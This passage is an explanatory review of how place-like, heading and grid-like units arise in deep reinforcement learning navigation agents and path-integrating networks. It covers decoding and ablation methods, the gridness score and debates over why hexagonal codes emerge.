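# Codes for self-location and goal direction in deep reinforcement learning navigation agents

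## What is a navigation agent, and what counts as a code for place, heading or goal?

A navigation agent is a program that moves through a space, usually a simulated one, to reach a destination. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network that learns to find routes by trial and error. It starts with random connection weights and acts more or less at random. When it reaches the destination, it receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour that led there more frequent. Since the late 2010s, researchers have recorded the activity inside such networks much as neuroscientists record from the brain of a rat in a maze. Some units respond mainly when the agent is in one part of the space, and others mainly when it faces a particular direction. A separate statistical model can often estimate the agent's position or the direction of its goal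 from the combined activity of many units.

Researchers use the word "code" for network activity that varies with the agent's place, heading or goal, but the word covers claims of very different strength. A unit may be more active in one corner of a room even though nothing else in the network depends on it. A goal direction read from the network's activity may reflect where the goal is, or only where the agent is already going.

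### Learning from reward

Training runs in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, takes an action $a_t$ such as a small turn or a step forward, and gets a reward $r_{t+1}$, which in navigation is often zero everywhere except at the goal. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes and remembers into a choice of action. Formally it is $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, the probability of each action given the current observation and the memory $h_t$. Training seeks a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

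$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the goal, an agent's return is about 0.83 if it will arrive in 20 steps and about 0.37 if it will arrive in 100. Training therefore favours short routes even without an explicit penalty for wandering.

The value function gives the return the agent can expect from its present situation if it keeps to its present policy. Many navigation agents learn by actor-critic training, in which one output branch of the network (the actor) produces the policy and another (the critic) estimates the value. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The critic can confuse a search for spatial codes because value depends on place. In the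 example above, value more than doubles between 100 steps and 20 steps from the goal, so a unit that only tracks expected reward will look like one that responds to the region around the goal.

A single observation seldom shows where the agent is, because a blank wall two metres ahead looks the same from many spots. Agents therefore usually use a recurrent network, which carries activity from one time step to the next. This activity is called the hidden state $h_t$, and the network computes it at each step from the new observation and the previous hidden state. Two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, have learned gates that control how much of the old activity is kept at each step. The hidden state serves as memory within an episode, which is one attempt from the start to the goal or the time limit, and then it resets. The weights stay fixed after training, so they can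 store facts that hold in every episode, but facts that are new in each episode have to come from the observations or the hidden state.

### Three tasks

The Morris water maze is a classic test of spatial memory in rodents. A mouse swims in a circular pool of opaque water that hides a platform, and over repeated trials it learns to use surrounding cues to reach the platform faster. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-dimensional version. Their arena is a square 300 units wide, with an invisible platform 20 units wide in the south-east. The agent has 12 sight lines across a field of view of one radian (about 57 degrees). Each line returns the colour and distance of the wall it meets, so an observation is 24 numbers. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or do nothing. It starts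 each episode at a random position and heading and has 200 steps to reach the platform, which earns a reward of 1. In the version they studied most, the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall, which is often out of view. The observations feed into a GRU of 16 units, followed by separate actor and critic branches.

In PointGoal navigation, the agent receives the coordinates of its destination relative to its starting point and must reach it through an unfamiliar building. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used agents without vision in digital replicas of real houses. At every step, the agent's LSTM receives the goal coordinates and the agent's current position and heading relative to the start, but no information about walls or furniture. Each action moves the agent 0.25 metres forward, turns it by 10 degrees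 or declares arrival. An episode is successful if the agent declares arrival within 0.2 metres of the goal. The agent is rewarded for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. Agents tested in new houses succeeded in about 95% of episodes, but success fell almost to zero when the experimenters limited the memory to a single step.

Multi-room mazes add walls and doorways, so the route to the goal differs from the straight line to it. In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) described an agent that explores a virtual space, finds the goal by a wandering path, and later has to return to it from elsewhere. Some of their mazes had barriers that forced a detour when closed and allowed a shortcut when open.

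These tasks differ in where the agent gets information about the goal, which affects what an experimenter can find. The platform in Liu and Borisyuk's arena never moves, so training can build its location into the weights, and the network's activity need not vary with it. In PointGoal, the agent receives the goal's location as an input at every step. The network needs to remember the location only when the goal changes between episodes and the agent has to discover it, and only in that case does reading the location from the hidden state count as reading a memory.

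### Spatial cells in animals

Researchers name units in artificial agents after cell types recorded in the hippocampal formation, a group of connected brain regions that includes the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration* lists the main types. Place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at a specific location. Head-direction cells fire when its head points in a specific direction, wherever the animal is. Border cells fire according to the animal's position relative to walls or edges. Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular hexagonal lattice over the whole environment (some authors call this lattice triangular). For artificial units, a statistic called the gridness score measures how closely an activity map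 matches this pattern.

Sensory landmarks and path integration both help drive all of these cells. Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. The term originally meant updating a stored vector pointing back to a home base, as an animal must do to return straight to its nest after a winding trip in the dark. If $g(x)$ is the activity that represents position $x$, a path integrator has to turn $g(x)$ into $g(x + \Delta x)$ when the animal moves by $\Delta x$.

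*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a grid code suits tracking position from movement. Place cells are easy to update, because the active cell and the movement determine which cell comes next, but they require a cell for every position. Cells with several randomly scattered firing fields can mark more positions by their combinations, but the update rule has to handle each combination separately. Grid cells come in modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice of firing fields, shifted relative to one another. In a one-dimensional toy version, a corridor has 60 positions, and three rings of cells have 3, 4 and 5 members. With each step forward, the active cell in each ring moves on by one, returning to the start after the last cell. These twelve cells give each of the 60 positions its own combination, whereas a place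 code would need 60 cells, and the same update rule works at every position.

Dorrell and Whittington consider the link between grid cells and path integration well established, because circuit models match recorded cells and damage to the grid system impaired path integration in experiments. According to the eLife assessment published with their review, the empirical support is less definitive than the review's framing sometimes suggests. Artificial networks call for even more caution. A unit is called "place-like", "grid-like" or "heading" because its activity map resembles an animal cell's, and the label implies nothing about how that map arises or what the network uses it for.

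### Two reference frames

An allocentric quantity is measured relative to the environment, like a compass bearing, and an egocentric quantity is measured relative to the agent's own position and facing direction, like "ahead and to the right". Suppose an agent is at (2,1) and its goal is at (5,5), where the first coordinate is east and the second is north. The displacement to the goal is (5 − 2, 5 − 1) = (3,4), and the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The goal's bearing is arctan(3/4) = 36.9 degrees east of north. With angles measured clockwise from north, the egocentric direction is this bearing minus the agent's heading. An agent facing north has heading 0, so its goal is 36.9 degrees to the right.

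| Quantity | At (2,1), facing north | After turning on the spot to face east | After one step north instead of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal's location | (5,5) | (5,5) | (5,5) |
| Agent's position | (2,1) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
| Heading | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| Displacement to goal | (3,4) | (3,4) | (3,3) |
| Distance to goal | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Allocentric goal direction | 36.9° east of north | 36.9° east of north | 45° east of north |
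| Egocentric goal direction | 36.9° right | 53.1° left | 45° right |

Turning on the spot changes only the agent's heading and egocentric goal direction, so it helps show which reference frame a unit follows. Ordinary journeys are less helpful. The egocentric and allocentric goal directions are equal while the agent faces north. In open space, an agent that turns towards its goal and then walks keeps the egocentric direction near zero for most of the trip, so that direction varies very little.

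Brain-imaging researchers have had to separate egocentric from allocentric frames in people. *Disentangling reference frames in the neural compass* compares two schemes for predicting which trials will produce similar brain activity. Two trials count as alike if the target lay on the same side of the person's body (egocentric) or in the same direction within the room (allocentric). Activity in parietal and retrosplenial cortex matched the egocentric scheme and not the allocentric one. *A Goal Direction Signal in the Human Entorhinal/Subicular Region* reports an allocentric signal in that region and an egocentric one in the precuneus, a part of the parietal lobe. Human brains apparently hold both kinds of goal direction, in different places. An artificial agent could hold either, or both mixed in one layer.

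### Tuned, decodable, used

The weakest claim about a code is that a unit is tuned to a quantity, meaning that its activity varies with that quantity in some orderly way. The standard evidence is a heatmap. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Liu and Borisyuk recorded the agent's position and the activity of every unit in the recurrent layer throughout 100 test episodes, then plotted how active each unit tended to be in each part of the environment. For heading, they drew an arrow in each compass direction, with its length showing how far the unit's activity rose above its average when the agent faced that way, and took the mean of the arrows. They did the same for activity below average. A long mean arrow indicates a unit that prefers one direction, but the score misses units that respond to several evenly spaced directions,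 because their arrows cancel. Heatmaps also depend on where the agent went. Some of the agents circled the arena, and their units' heatmaps show the shape of the circuit.

A quantity can also be decodable from the population without any single unit being tuned to it alone. If one unit's activity equals $x + y$ and another's equals $x - y$, neither follows only the east-west coordinate $x$, but half their sum is exactly $x$. A decoder is a separate model that finds such combinations. The experimenter records many hidden states together with the true value of the quantity, then fits the decoder to predict that value from the hidden state, leaving the agent's own weights unchanged. A linear decoder predicts $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, a weighted sum of the units' activities plus a constant, with weights chosen to make the squared errors small. For yes-or-no quantities, the decoder can be a linear classifier.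 Wijmans and colleagues used one to tell from their agents' memory whether the last action had ended in a collision, and it was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hidden states can have thousands of units, many of them strongly correlated, and a plain linear fit will then balance huge positive weights against huge negative ones to match noise in the recordings. Ridge regression discourages this by minimising

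$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ forces smaller weights. A multilayer decoder is itself a small neural network and can capture curved relationships that no weighted sum can. For angles, experimenters commonly decode the sine and cosine, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours although the numbers are far apart.

The more powerful the decoder, the harder it is to interpret a success. Distance to the goal is not a weighted sum of the displacement's two components, but a multilayer decoder that receives (3,4) can learn to output 5 even if the agent's network never computed distance. Linear decoders have a milder version of this problem. Displacement is the goal's coordinates minus the agent's, which is a weighted sum, so a linear decoder can recover it from any network that merely holds both sets of coordinates. In PointGoal, both arrive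 as inputs. Egocentric displacement is a stronger test because converting to the agent's frame multiplies the displacement by the sine and cosine of the heading, and a weighted sum cannot multiply one activity by another.

A decoder can memorise the examples it is fitted on, so experimenters test it on held-out recordings. They should hold out whole episodes, because consecutive time steps are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies of the test data into the fitting data. If the claim is about memory of a new place, the test should use environments that are new to both the agent and the decoder.

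A decoder can be accurate on held-out data even if training did not produce the code. A recurrent network with random weights mixes its recent inputs into its hidden state, so if those inputs carry spatial information, some of it will be decodable from that state. The proper comparison is therefore an untrained network that receives the same inputs. Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained agent along the trained agent's paths and fitted decoders to both agents' memories to predict which parts of the house were open floor. They measured overlap between the predicted and true maps as the area common to both divided by the area that either covers. It averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one, and training accounts for the 20-point difference. Some of the accuracy comes from the decoder, which has learned typical house layouts and will put a second wall opposite the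 first to make a corridor.

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* reports that networks built to recognise objects in photographs contained units that met criteria for place, border and head-direction cells when shown views from a simulated agent moving through a virtual room. Position and heading could also be decoded, even from networks with random weights, and still could be after the most strongly tuned units were removed. None of these networks had learned to navigate. The three eLife reviewers disagreed about the conclusion that such cell types are superfluous to spatial cognition. One found the claims about cell types convincingly supported, and two thought they went too far. One of those two suspected that distinctive features on the walls of that particular room made the task easy. The other objected that such a control does not by itself discredit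 spatial cells, because one has to show that real cells do no better. That reviewer added that judging what tuned units contribute would require silencing them in a network while it navigates. The published reply was that the work offers a null hypothesis rather than a model of the brain. That hypothesis is hard to dismiss, and it applies directly to agents with visual input.

The reviewer's last demand is for evidence that the network's behaviour depends on the code, which requires an intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter silences chosen units and tests what the network can no longer do, ideally comparing the result with that of silencing the same number of other units. In code substitution, the experimenter replaces part of the network's activity with activity recorded elsewhere and checks whether behaviour changes to match. Wijmans and colleagues did something related when they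 copied an agent's final memory into a second agent about to make the same trip. The second agent's path-efficiency score was 13 points higher than with an empty memory. The experimenters had trained the second agent to navigate with such transplants, so the gain shows that the memory held information useful for navigation, but it is weaker evidence that the first agent used that information itself.

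### Goal, direction, target and action

"The agent represents its goal" can mean any of four things. In a variation on the earlier example, the agent is at (2,1), facing north, and the experimenter has moved the reward from (0,5) to (5,5). The agent sets off for the old location.

- The goal's location is (5,5), and stays there however the agent moves.
- The goal direction is the straight line from the agent to the goal, 36.9 degrees to the right, whatever route the agent takes.
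- The chosen target is the location the agent is currently heading for. Here it is (0,5), which lies 26.6 degrees to the left.
- The next action is a single movement. If a wall blocks the way to the left, it may be a turn to the right, away from the target.

On an ordinary successful run across open ground, the agent's target is the goal and its actions lead straight there, so a decoder fitted to one of these variables will often predict the others. The variables also differ in how an experimenter obtains the true values needed to fit a decoder. The simulator stores the goal's location, from which the goal direction can be calculated, and the log records each action. The simulator doesn't store the chosen target, so the experimenter has to infer it from behaviour or design the task so that only one destination could explain the path. Liu and Borisyuk saw agents head for a corner of the arena,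 typically the one most directly in view, and only then correct course for the platform. The corner could be a chosen target, but an agent that habitually moves forward until a wall fills its view would take the same path without needing to represent any target.

Work on animals suggests that the timing of a recording also matters. Poucet and Hok (2017) point out that an animal needs to remember the goal's location only during a particular phase of navigation, when it decides which direction to take or plans a path. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* cites consistent recordings, in which cells that respond at a distant target location also fired at the outset, while the animal was deciding on its destination. If artificial agents behave similarly, a decoder that averages over a whole episode could miss a goal code present only in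 the first few steps.

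## How do grid-like units arise in trained networks?

The best-known grid-like units in an artificial agent arose in a network trained without goals or rewards. They belong to the agent that finds its way back to a remembered goal in multi-room mazes. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a separate "grid network" to do path integration in an empty arena, as they describe in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. The training was supervised, which means that at every step the algorithm compared the network's output with the correct answer and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference.

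The grid network later became one component of the agent, but it kept its own training signal. Reward changed weights only in the rest of the agent, so it did not shape the grid-like units, even if they help the agent navigate.

### Inside the grid network

The training data are the paths of a simulated rat that wanders around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A learned transformation of the rat's true starting position and heading sets the network's initial state. At each time step the network then receives the rat's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning speed. It never receives the rat's later positions, so it has to track them by adding up the movements.

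The three numbers enter an LSTM with 128 units. The LSTM feeds a linear layer of 512 units, each of which is a plain weighted sum of the LSTM's activities. During training, dropout silences a random half of these units at every time step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. The linear layer feeds two groups of output units, 256 for place and 12 for heading.

The correct answers for the outputs come from simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Before training, the experimenters scatter 256 place-cell centres $\mu_i$ at random over the arena. When the rat is at $x$, the target activity of place cell $i$ is

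$$c_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The numerator is a Gaussian bump around the cell's centre, and the denominator makes all 256 activities add up to 1. The width $\sigma$ was only 1 centimetre, while the centres were more than 10 centimetres apart on average. If the rat is 6 centimetres from the nearest centre and 8 from the next, the two numerators are $e^{-18}$ and $e^{-32}$, so the nearer cell's target is over a million times larger. In effect, the network learned to classify the rat's position into one of 256 tiles. The 12 heading targets are similar, with a bump around each preferred direction.

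Training minimises the cross-entropy between targets and outputs,

$$L = -\sum_i c_i \log y_i - \sum_j h_j \log z_j$$

where $y_i$ and $z_j$ are the network's predictions for place and heading, and $h_j$ are the heading targets. The loss is small when the network assigns high activity to the cells that ought to be active.

Banino and colleagues supplied place cells and head-direction cells but not grid cells. They justify this by noting that, in rat pups, place and head-direction cells appear before mature grid cells. This is reasonable for a model of the brain, but it means that any grids that form depend on the place code they chose.

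After 15 seconds of wandering, the position decoded from the trained network's place outputs was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

### Measuring how grid-like a unit is

The gridness score is computed from a unit's activity map. The experimenter slides a copy of the map over the original and records how well the two match at every shift. This produces a second map, the spatial autocorrelogram. If the activity pattern is hexagonal, the autocorrelogram has a peak in the centre, where the copy has not moved, and six more peaks in a ring around it.

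The next step is to cut out that ring, rotate it and correlate it with the original. A hexagonal ring matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. The gridness score is the lowest correlation at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest correlation at 30, 90 and 150. The table shows this calculation for four invented maps.

| Invented map | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | Gridness |
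|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hexagonal lattice | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.55 − (−0.10) = 0.65 |
| Faint hexagonal lattice | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Square lattice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80 |
| Parallel stripes | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 − 0.40 = −0.50 |

A perfectly regular square lattice gets the worst score of the four, because the score measures hexagonal symmetry and not regularity in general.

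Banino and colleagues repeated the calculation with wider and wider rings and kept the highest score for each unit. Taking the best of several attempts raises scores even for maps with no lattice, so they needed to know what scores the same procedure yields by chance. They used a field shuffle, in which an algorithm divides a unit's map into its separate patches of activity, moves the peak of each patch to a random place and rebuilds the patch around it. The shuffled map has much the same patches in a random arrangement. They did this 100 times per unit and took the score that only 5% of the shuffled maps exceeded. Averaged over units, this threshold was 0.37, so the faint lattice in the table would fail. They also computed a threshold from 500 untrained networks, but it was more lenient, so they used the one from the shuffle.

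In the trained network, 129 of 512 units (25.2%) passed the 5% threshold for grid-like activity, compared with about 26 expected to pass even if none had a real lattice. Another 10.2% of the units resembled head-direction cells, 8.7% resembled border cells, and a few resembled place cells. In the grid-like units, the distance between neighbouring patches of activity ranged from 28 to 115 centimetres and clustered around 47, 70 and 106. Each cluster was about 1.5 times the scale of the one before, a ratio similar to that between modules of rodent grid cells.

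When Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. In a circular arena, 21.9% were grid-like, and their scales formed two clusters instead of three. Without regularization such as dropout, no grid-like units appeared. The retrainings varied only the random starting weights and the random placement of the simulated cells, so they show that the grids recur across runs, but not whether they depend on the choices that stayed the same in all 100.

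### Changing the design

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei made different choices and got different lattices. They gave the animal's speed and direction to a recurrent network of just 100 units. They trained two output units to give the animal's east-west and north-south coordinates, rather than to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. Training minimised the squared error plus penalties for large weights and high activity, and they added noise to every unit.

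Some units developed several patches of activity on a regular lattice, but the lattice's shape depended on the arena's. Networks trained in a square arena tended to form rectangular lattices, which would score too low on gridness to count as grid-like. In triangular and hexagonal arenas, the lattices were closer to the pattern found in animals. Other units were active along one wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular activity maps. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like units late, which is roughly the order in which the corresponding cells appear in young rats.

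Real grid cells usually keep their hexagonal pattern in a square box. Cueva and Wei point out that laboratory rats have probably been in spaces of many shapes, and they suggest raising rats in a single square enclosure to see if their grid cells develop a square pattern. The lattices in Cueva and Wei's networks also repeated only a few times across the arena, fewer than in recordings from animals. Still, their network experiment established early on that training a network to track position from movement can produce periodic units without place-cell targets, though it gave no reason to expect hexagons in particular.

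Even with place-cell targets, whether hexagonal grids form depends on training settings unrelated to navigation. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, retrained a network much like Banino's while varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, and gradient clipping, which caps that adjustment. Of the four combinations of high or low rate and strict or loose clipping, only a low rate with strict clipping produced hexagonal grids. Four-sided lattices were widespread with a high rate and no clipping. Banino and colleagues had used a very low rate and very strict clipping.

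Li and colleagues also trained the network with simulated place cells that covered only part of the room. It still reached a very low error, but without any apparent grid structure. When they trained a network with no memory to predict place-cell activity from a single camera image, its units showed grid-like maps. Path integration cannot explain these maps, because a network without memory cannot add up movements. Li and colleagues conclude that grid coding is an efficient way to represent space whatever the input. A more skeptical reading is that the place-cell targets produced the grids, since both this network and the path-integrating one were trained on them.

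### The pattern-formation account and its critics

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019), Sorscher and colleagues showed how training targets could produce grid-like units. Dorrell and Whittington explain the argument in their review and trace its central link to earlier work by Dordek and colleagues.

The argument considers a layer of units whose weighted sums must reproduce the activity of many place cells. If the layer has limited capacity, it does best by capturing the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in that activity. When the place cells cover the space evenly, these patterns are waves, meaning smooth stripes of high and low activity. The shape of the place cells' firing fields determines which wavelengths account for the most variation. If the fields are Gaussian bumps, the strength of the waves falls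 off smoothly as they get shorter, and no particular wavelength stands out. One wavelength does stand out when each field is a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bump minus a wider one.

The wavelength is easy to calculate. If the two bumps have widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and equal volume, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is

$$\hat f(k) = e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

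This is zero at $k=0$ and reaches its maximum where

$$k^2 = \frac{4\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}$$

If the widths were 10 and 20 centimetres, for example, then $k^2 = 4 \times 0.693/300 \approx 0.0092$, so $k \approx 0.096$ radians per centimetre. The favoured wavelength would be $2\pi/k$, or about 65 centimetres. Waves of this length are equally strong in every direction, and a layer can combine them in various ways.

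Hexagonal patterns arise when activity cannot be negative, as with the firing rate of a neuron. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice with values from −2 to 2. Three waves with directions 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice with values from −1.5 to 3. Because the hexagonal lattice has shallower troughs, it takes less added activity to keep the whole pattern from going negative. In the example, neighbouring peaks of the hexagonal lattice are $2/\sqrt{3}$ wavelengths apart, about 75 centimetres.

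Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete criticized this line of work in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Sorscher and colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, and Schaeffer and colleagues published two further rebuttals in 2023. Dorrell and Whittington identify two disputed claims. The first is that grids appear only with finely tuned training settings. The second is that the theory needs difference-of-Gaussian targets, while plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better and many targets that are more realistic produce no grids.

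Both sides can accept much of the second point. According to the theory's mathematics, targets with no favoured wavelength should not produce hexagonal grids, so networks that fail to form them under such targets don't refute the theory, but they do limit what it explains. In the calculation above, the experimenter's choice of two widths set the lattice spacing before any network began to learn.

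Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the tuning objection fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. They take the objection about the choice of targets more seriously, because there is currently no evidence for the link between place and grid cells that the theory requires. The tuning objection deserves more weight for navigation agents than they give it. Evolution had a long time to find unusual settings if they were useful, whereas an agent's designers choose settings that make it reach its goals. Grids that need a narrow range of learning rates are unlikely to appear in such an agent unless somebody looks for them.

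Under this account, a clean hexagonal lattice would also be surprising in Banino's network, because its targets were built from plain Gaussians and its linear units could be negative. Dorrell and Whittington, citing Sorscher and colleagues, mention a concern that the network's grid-like units are no more grid-like than low-pass filtered noise, which is random speckle blurred into smooth blobs. The field shuffle may not rule this out, because it places patches at random, so some land close together and others leave large gaps. The blobs in blurred noise are more evenly spaced, and that alone could lift more than 5% of such maps above the threshold. Comparing the units with blurred noise would have been a stricter test than comparing them with shuffled patches.

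### What path integration adds

If the favoured wavelength does produce hexagonal maps, path integration is not needed for the hexagonal pattern alone. Dorrell and Whittington review several models that form hexagonal units without it. One, by Pettersen and colleagues, requires only that the distance between the activity patterns of nearby positions match the physical distance, and that activity be non-negative, with a fixed overall size and a penalty on its sum. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds a related condition into the recurrent network and proposes it as a general cause of hexagonal patterns.

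In these models without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas each module in an animal has a single orientation. A shared orientation allows one update rule to work at every position. It is a disadvantage if the code only has to mark positions, because if one cell responds identically at two places, so does every other cell in the module. When the models must also update position from movement, the lattices align.

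To see which pressures lead to which code, Dorrell and Whittington optimised a set of non-negative activity patterns under different requirements. One was whether the code had to support path integration. Another was how the training loss treats positions that the code already separates well. A "linear" loss keeps favouring greater separation between them. A "nonlinear" loss stops once two positions are far enough apart, so effort goes to the pairs that are still hard to distinguish. With fewer units than positions, the best codes were these:

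| | No path integration | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear loss | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

With more units than positions, place cells were best in all four cases.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that can also be updated from movement, under biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. This is a persuasive account of animals because it explains the aligned modules as well as the hexagonal firing patterns, but it leaves gaps that matter for trained networks. They write that exactly which constraints are necessary is still unclear, particularly for ordinary recurrent networks. No model of the kind they review reproduces the cells that combine a grid pattern with a preferred heading, which are central to the leading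 circuit models of path integration.

In some ordinary recurrent networks with grid-like units, a separate population of band-like units seems to do the path integration, and the network still works when the grid-like units are ablated (see "Does changing these codes change where the agent goes?"). Dorrell and Whittington credit Chu and colleagues with the explanation. The network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional sums, which the band-like units store, and the hexagonal units then form from the bands because the loss favours one wavelength. In those networks, the grid-like units look more like a product of the training targets than the mechanism that tracks position.

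### The doughnut behind the grid

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, treat why a code repeats and why its units look hexagonal as separate questions. When an animal walks one full lattice spacing in either of two directions, every cell in a single grid module returns to its earlier activity. The module's possible activity patterns therefore form a torus, a surface that closes on itself in two directions like the skin of a doughnut.

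One argument is that either of two requirements makes the network's activity patterns form a torus. The first is path integration. Movements in the plane can be added in any order, so three steps east and two north end in the same place as two north and three east. If the activity patterns must combine in the same way, while varying continuously and staying within a bounded range, a classification theorem shows that they can only form a torus. The second requirement is that the surface formed by the patterns be flat, meaning that distances measured along it locally behave as they do on a floor. A flat surface that is finite and has no edges must be a torus or a Klein bottle, and the Klein bottle is ruled out because it does not keep left and right distinct.

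Both arguments depend heavily on the assumption that the code has no edges. Xu and colleagues specify that this assumption concerns the code, not the room. But a network that only works in one walled arena could represent the arena as an ordinary sheet with a boundary and still track position correctly inside it.

To find out what activity on a torus implies for single units, Xu and colleagues built a small network that receives coordinates and forces its activity onto a torus of adjustable size. The loss required only that short distances in space correspond to proportional distances in activity. Hexagonal maps emerged at intermediate sizes, while small tori gave diffuse maps and large ones gave maps closer to squares. Xu and colleagues leave open why the maps become hexagonal.

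If they are right, the gridness score measures the less essential part of the code. A square lattice also repeats in two directions and gives a torus, but its gridness score is close to the lowest possible. An agent could integrate its path well using a periodic code, and an experimenter who counted only units scoring above 0.37 would report that it had no such code.

### Grids without place-cell targets

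Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, report hexagonal units in a network trained without simulated place cells, which substantially weakens the objection about targets. Their recurrent network has 2,048 units. At each step it receives the agent's speed, how far the agent has turned, and the current sensory observation with some entries blanked out, and it is trained to predict the next complete observation. The simulated observations vary smoothly across space, so they are similar at nearby places. Half the units receive these inputs directly, and the other half receive input only from other units.

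After training, 58 units passed a gridness threshold of 0.3, most of them in the half without direct input. Another 307 units were place-like. This is the strongest evidence so far that a general objective can produce both grid-like and place-like units, but the grid-like units emerge much less reliably. Across ten runs from different random starts, the network averaged 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9) and 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2). Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the variation comes from how the gridness score handles lattices distorted near the walls. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the number of grid-like units in the main network from 58 to 542.

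Unusually, each unit in the network could only excite or only inhibit the others, as neurons do, and the units had no adjustable baseline activity. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule about excitation and inhibition, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and the remaining maps were mostly irregular stripes and patches. These counts may overstate the rule's effect. Across the ten runs that kept the rule, the count varied so much that 58 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and 3 is about 1.4 below it, so comparing one run of each kind would be weak evidence.

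Wang and colleagues also varied the noise, how much of the observation was blanked out and how fast activity fades, in 1,000 combinations. Place-like units appeared in almost all of them. Grid-like maps were more common with high noise and did not form when too much of the observation was blanked out. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) gives a more general theoretical argument that training a recurrent network to predict what comes next leads to path integration and hexagonal codes. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that in practice this holds only for some designs.

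### What to expect from an agent trained to navigate

If researchers design a network to produce grid-like units and it does, that is weak evidence that navigation requires them. Banino et al. used place-cell targets, heavy dropout and small, clipped weight updates, a setup that would have produced much the same units whether or not an agent later used them to find a goal. Strong evidence would require grid-like units to emerge in a network trained only to reach goals, under a setup that could easily have failed to produce them.

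Typical agents of that kind face few of the pressures that produced grids in the networks above. A PointGoal agent doesn't need to integrate its own movements because it receives its position as an input, and Liu and Borisyuk's agent has less need to because it can see the walls. Neither agent has to report where it is, and knowing its position affects its reward only by changing which actions it chooses.

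A small maze that an agent can treat as a few dozen distinct places, in a network with hundreds of units, meets Dorrell and Whittington's condition for place cells to be the best code, with or without path integration. Their result applies only loosely to LSTMs and GRUs, because it assumes non-negative activity and the hidden units in these networks can go below zero. But it gives a reason to expect place-like units more than grid-like ones in agents trained with reward.

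## Do place-like and heading units appear when reward is the main training signal?

Agents trained with reward alone develop place-like units in some experiments, but a small change in design, such as whether the agent can choose "go north" or only "go forward", can make those units disappear. Units that depend on heading appear more often, though mostly in forms that a network with visual input might contain anyway. None of the four main experiments below used simulated place cells as training targets. But in two of them, some networks learned from position or heading labels as well as reward, and those labels account for many of the clearest codes.

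### How the choice of actions shapes the units

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space*, trained agents in a simulated square room 2.75 metres wide with coloured walls. In their guidance task, the goal was a fixed, unmarked spot. In the aiming task, the goal was marked by a red cylinder that moved to a new random position every 10 trials. In both tasks, the agent started from a random position, lost a point for every step and gained a point at the goal.

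The agent sees a 48-by-12-pixel colour image that spans 240 degrees. Three layers of image filters feed a layer of 50 units, which feeds outputs that estimate the value of each available action. The network has no recurrence, so any information it has about position must come from the current image.

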